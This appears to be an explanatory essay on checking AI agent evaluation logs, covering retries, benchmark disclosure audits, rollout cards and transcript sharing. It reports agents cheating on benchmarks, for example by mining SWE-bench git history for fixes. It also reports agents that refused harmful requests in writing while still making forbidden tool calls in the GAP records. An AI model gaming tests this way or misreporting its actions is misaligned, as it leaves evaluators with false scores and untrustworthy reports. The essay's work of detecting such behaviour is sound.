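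An evaluator who finds a fault in an episode can mark it as invalid with `invalidate_samples`, which records the time and, optionally, an author and reason. The mark lasts only if the evaluator saves the log. UK AISI's *Eval Sets* describes a feature that runs many evaluations together and automatically retries any that fail or whose logs contain invalidated episodes. The automatic retry is convenient when a fault affected passes and failures alike, but if the evaluator has read and invalidated only failures, the agent gets a second chance at just those tasks. Eval sets also clean up the logs of failed runs, so an evaluator who wants to compare first attempts with retries should keep copies.

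When a grade is corrected, Inspect keeps the original and every later grade in the score's history, and records who made the change and why if the evaluator supplies this. Anyone can then recompute the score with and without the corrections. Reading someone else's log is safe, but UK AISI warns that retrying or re-grading it runs code named in the log, so evaluators should do this only with logs from a trusted source.

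### What benchmark papers disclose

Outsiders can repeat these checks only if the evaluator publishes enough information. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static ones. A single auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields, based on the paper and its public code:

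| Field | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean of the papers' scores | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The scaffold field, which the static papers don't have, slightly raises the agent papers' mean, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers it. Without that field, the agent papers would average 0.36. The gap between the two groups' means comes from the other fields, mainly cost and benchmark identity.

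The means are rough, partly because the auditor had only the abstract and the code repository's documentation for two agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench. The cost scores also look inconsistent. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero even though it reported training time. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a second auditor might score some papers differently, and that a paper with poor disclosure may describe a carefully run evaluation. The audit covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how well later papers report their results.

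None of the eight agent papers identified its environment by a digest, a code calculated from the contents of a container image. This finding depends less on judgement than the others. Several papers gave a tag, but a tag is just a name that the developers can later attach to a different image. A digest is easy to publish and would let a reader confirm that two runs used the same image.

Larger collections of results have similar gaps. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a public dashboard of model scores, finds that 78% of results are missing at least one setup detail, most often the output length or sampling settings.

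Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a template that a harness can fill in automatically after each run. It includes the grader's version, a digest of the environment, the run date and the number of failures of each type. It has no field for the number of graded episodes. Adding the planned, graded and passed counts would let a reader calculate the bounds on the score. In the invented run, those counts are 500, 460 and 184 before any reruns.

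### Sharing the records

Masters and colleagues want evaluators to publish episode records along with the score. Their proposed format, a rollout card, contains the task, the agent's actions, the environment's responses and any failures. It also includes the rule used to calculate the score and a "drops manifest", a list of what the score left out. In the invented run, the manifest for the 40.0% score would list the 40 ungraded episodes.

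The rule matters because the same records can support very different scores. Masters and colleagues re-graded saved submissions to MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The pass rate was 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "pass rate" can't tell which definition was used. A rollout card lets others calculate the score under the other definition, although, as Masters and colleagues concede, it can't prevent an evaluator from choosing the more flattering one.

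CAISI also encourages evaluators to share transcripts. Because SWE-bench's logs were public, outsiders could assess the effect of the git-history leak after someone discovered it. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, whereas its own agents had access. The benchmark's documentation had no clear rule on internet access.

The main argument against sharing transcripts is contamination. A published transcript can contain the solution to a task, and a future model may be trained on it or find it online during a test. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, which keeps the rest usable. The errors in that subset also have to be representative, or readers will be misled about how the run went.

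Developers may also want to protect trade secrets, such as the scaffold's prompts or a model's reasoning. In such cases, CAISI recommends publishing the configuration and the method used to review the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. This protects the material better than open publication, but the public has to trust the evaluators.

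An evaluator with either concern could still publish more than the score, such as a table with one row per episode that gives a coded task number, the attempt number, the grade, any error or limit reached, and the token count. The table would contain no solutions, prompts or reasoning, but readers could still check for missing episodes, calculate the bounds and compare error rates between models. They would need the transcripts only to check whether the grades were right.

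### Would better benchmarks make log checks unnecessary?

Checking logs is useful even when a benchmark has been built carefully. Kirgis and colleagues accept that, in theory, a properly specified and built benchmark would leave no faults to find in the logs, but they argue that developers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer. A more basic reason is that many faults lie outside the benchmark. A provider may ignore a reasoning setting, or a scaffold may delete the model's earlier reasoning, and either can change the score even if the tasks have no faults.

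Better benchmark design reduces the work of checking logs. CAISI recommends deleting git histories that contain solutions, protecting the files used for grading and adding tests that agents can't see. But evaluators often learn from logs which of these protections they need. CAISI found gaps in its own prompts by searching transcripts for cheating, and it warns that new models may find new ways to cheat on a benchmark that was sound for earlier ones.

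### Are outcomes all that matter?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, so when an agent succeeds through an unexpected shortcut, it matters whether it would still succeed after a small change in the scaffold or environment. They are replying to people who argue that the agent deserves credit for the shortcut.

The argument is right about shortcuts that would also be available in real work, such as downloading a program's source code to study a vulnerability, which a human expert would do too. But a programmer with a new bug can't look up a fix that hasn't been written yet, so a pass that depends on finding the fix in the project's history is little evidence of skill at fixing bugs.

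The recorded outcome may also differ from the one people care about. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study that found project maintainers would not accept half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. Some recorded scores reflect no real outcome, as when a harness stores a zero for a conversation that never reached the grader.

Masters and colleagues found a more serious mismatch in the public records of GAP, a test of whether agents refuse harmful requests. Of 4,855 episodes in which the agent's written response was safe, 1,002 (20.6%) also included a forbidden tool call. In 997 of those 1,002, the agent had refused the request in writing. Even an evaluator who cares only about outcomes would need the log to find these calls, because the written responses gave no sign of them.
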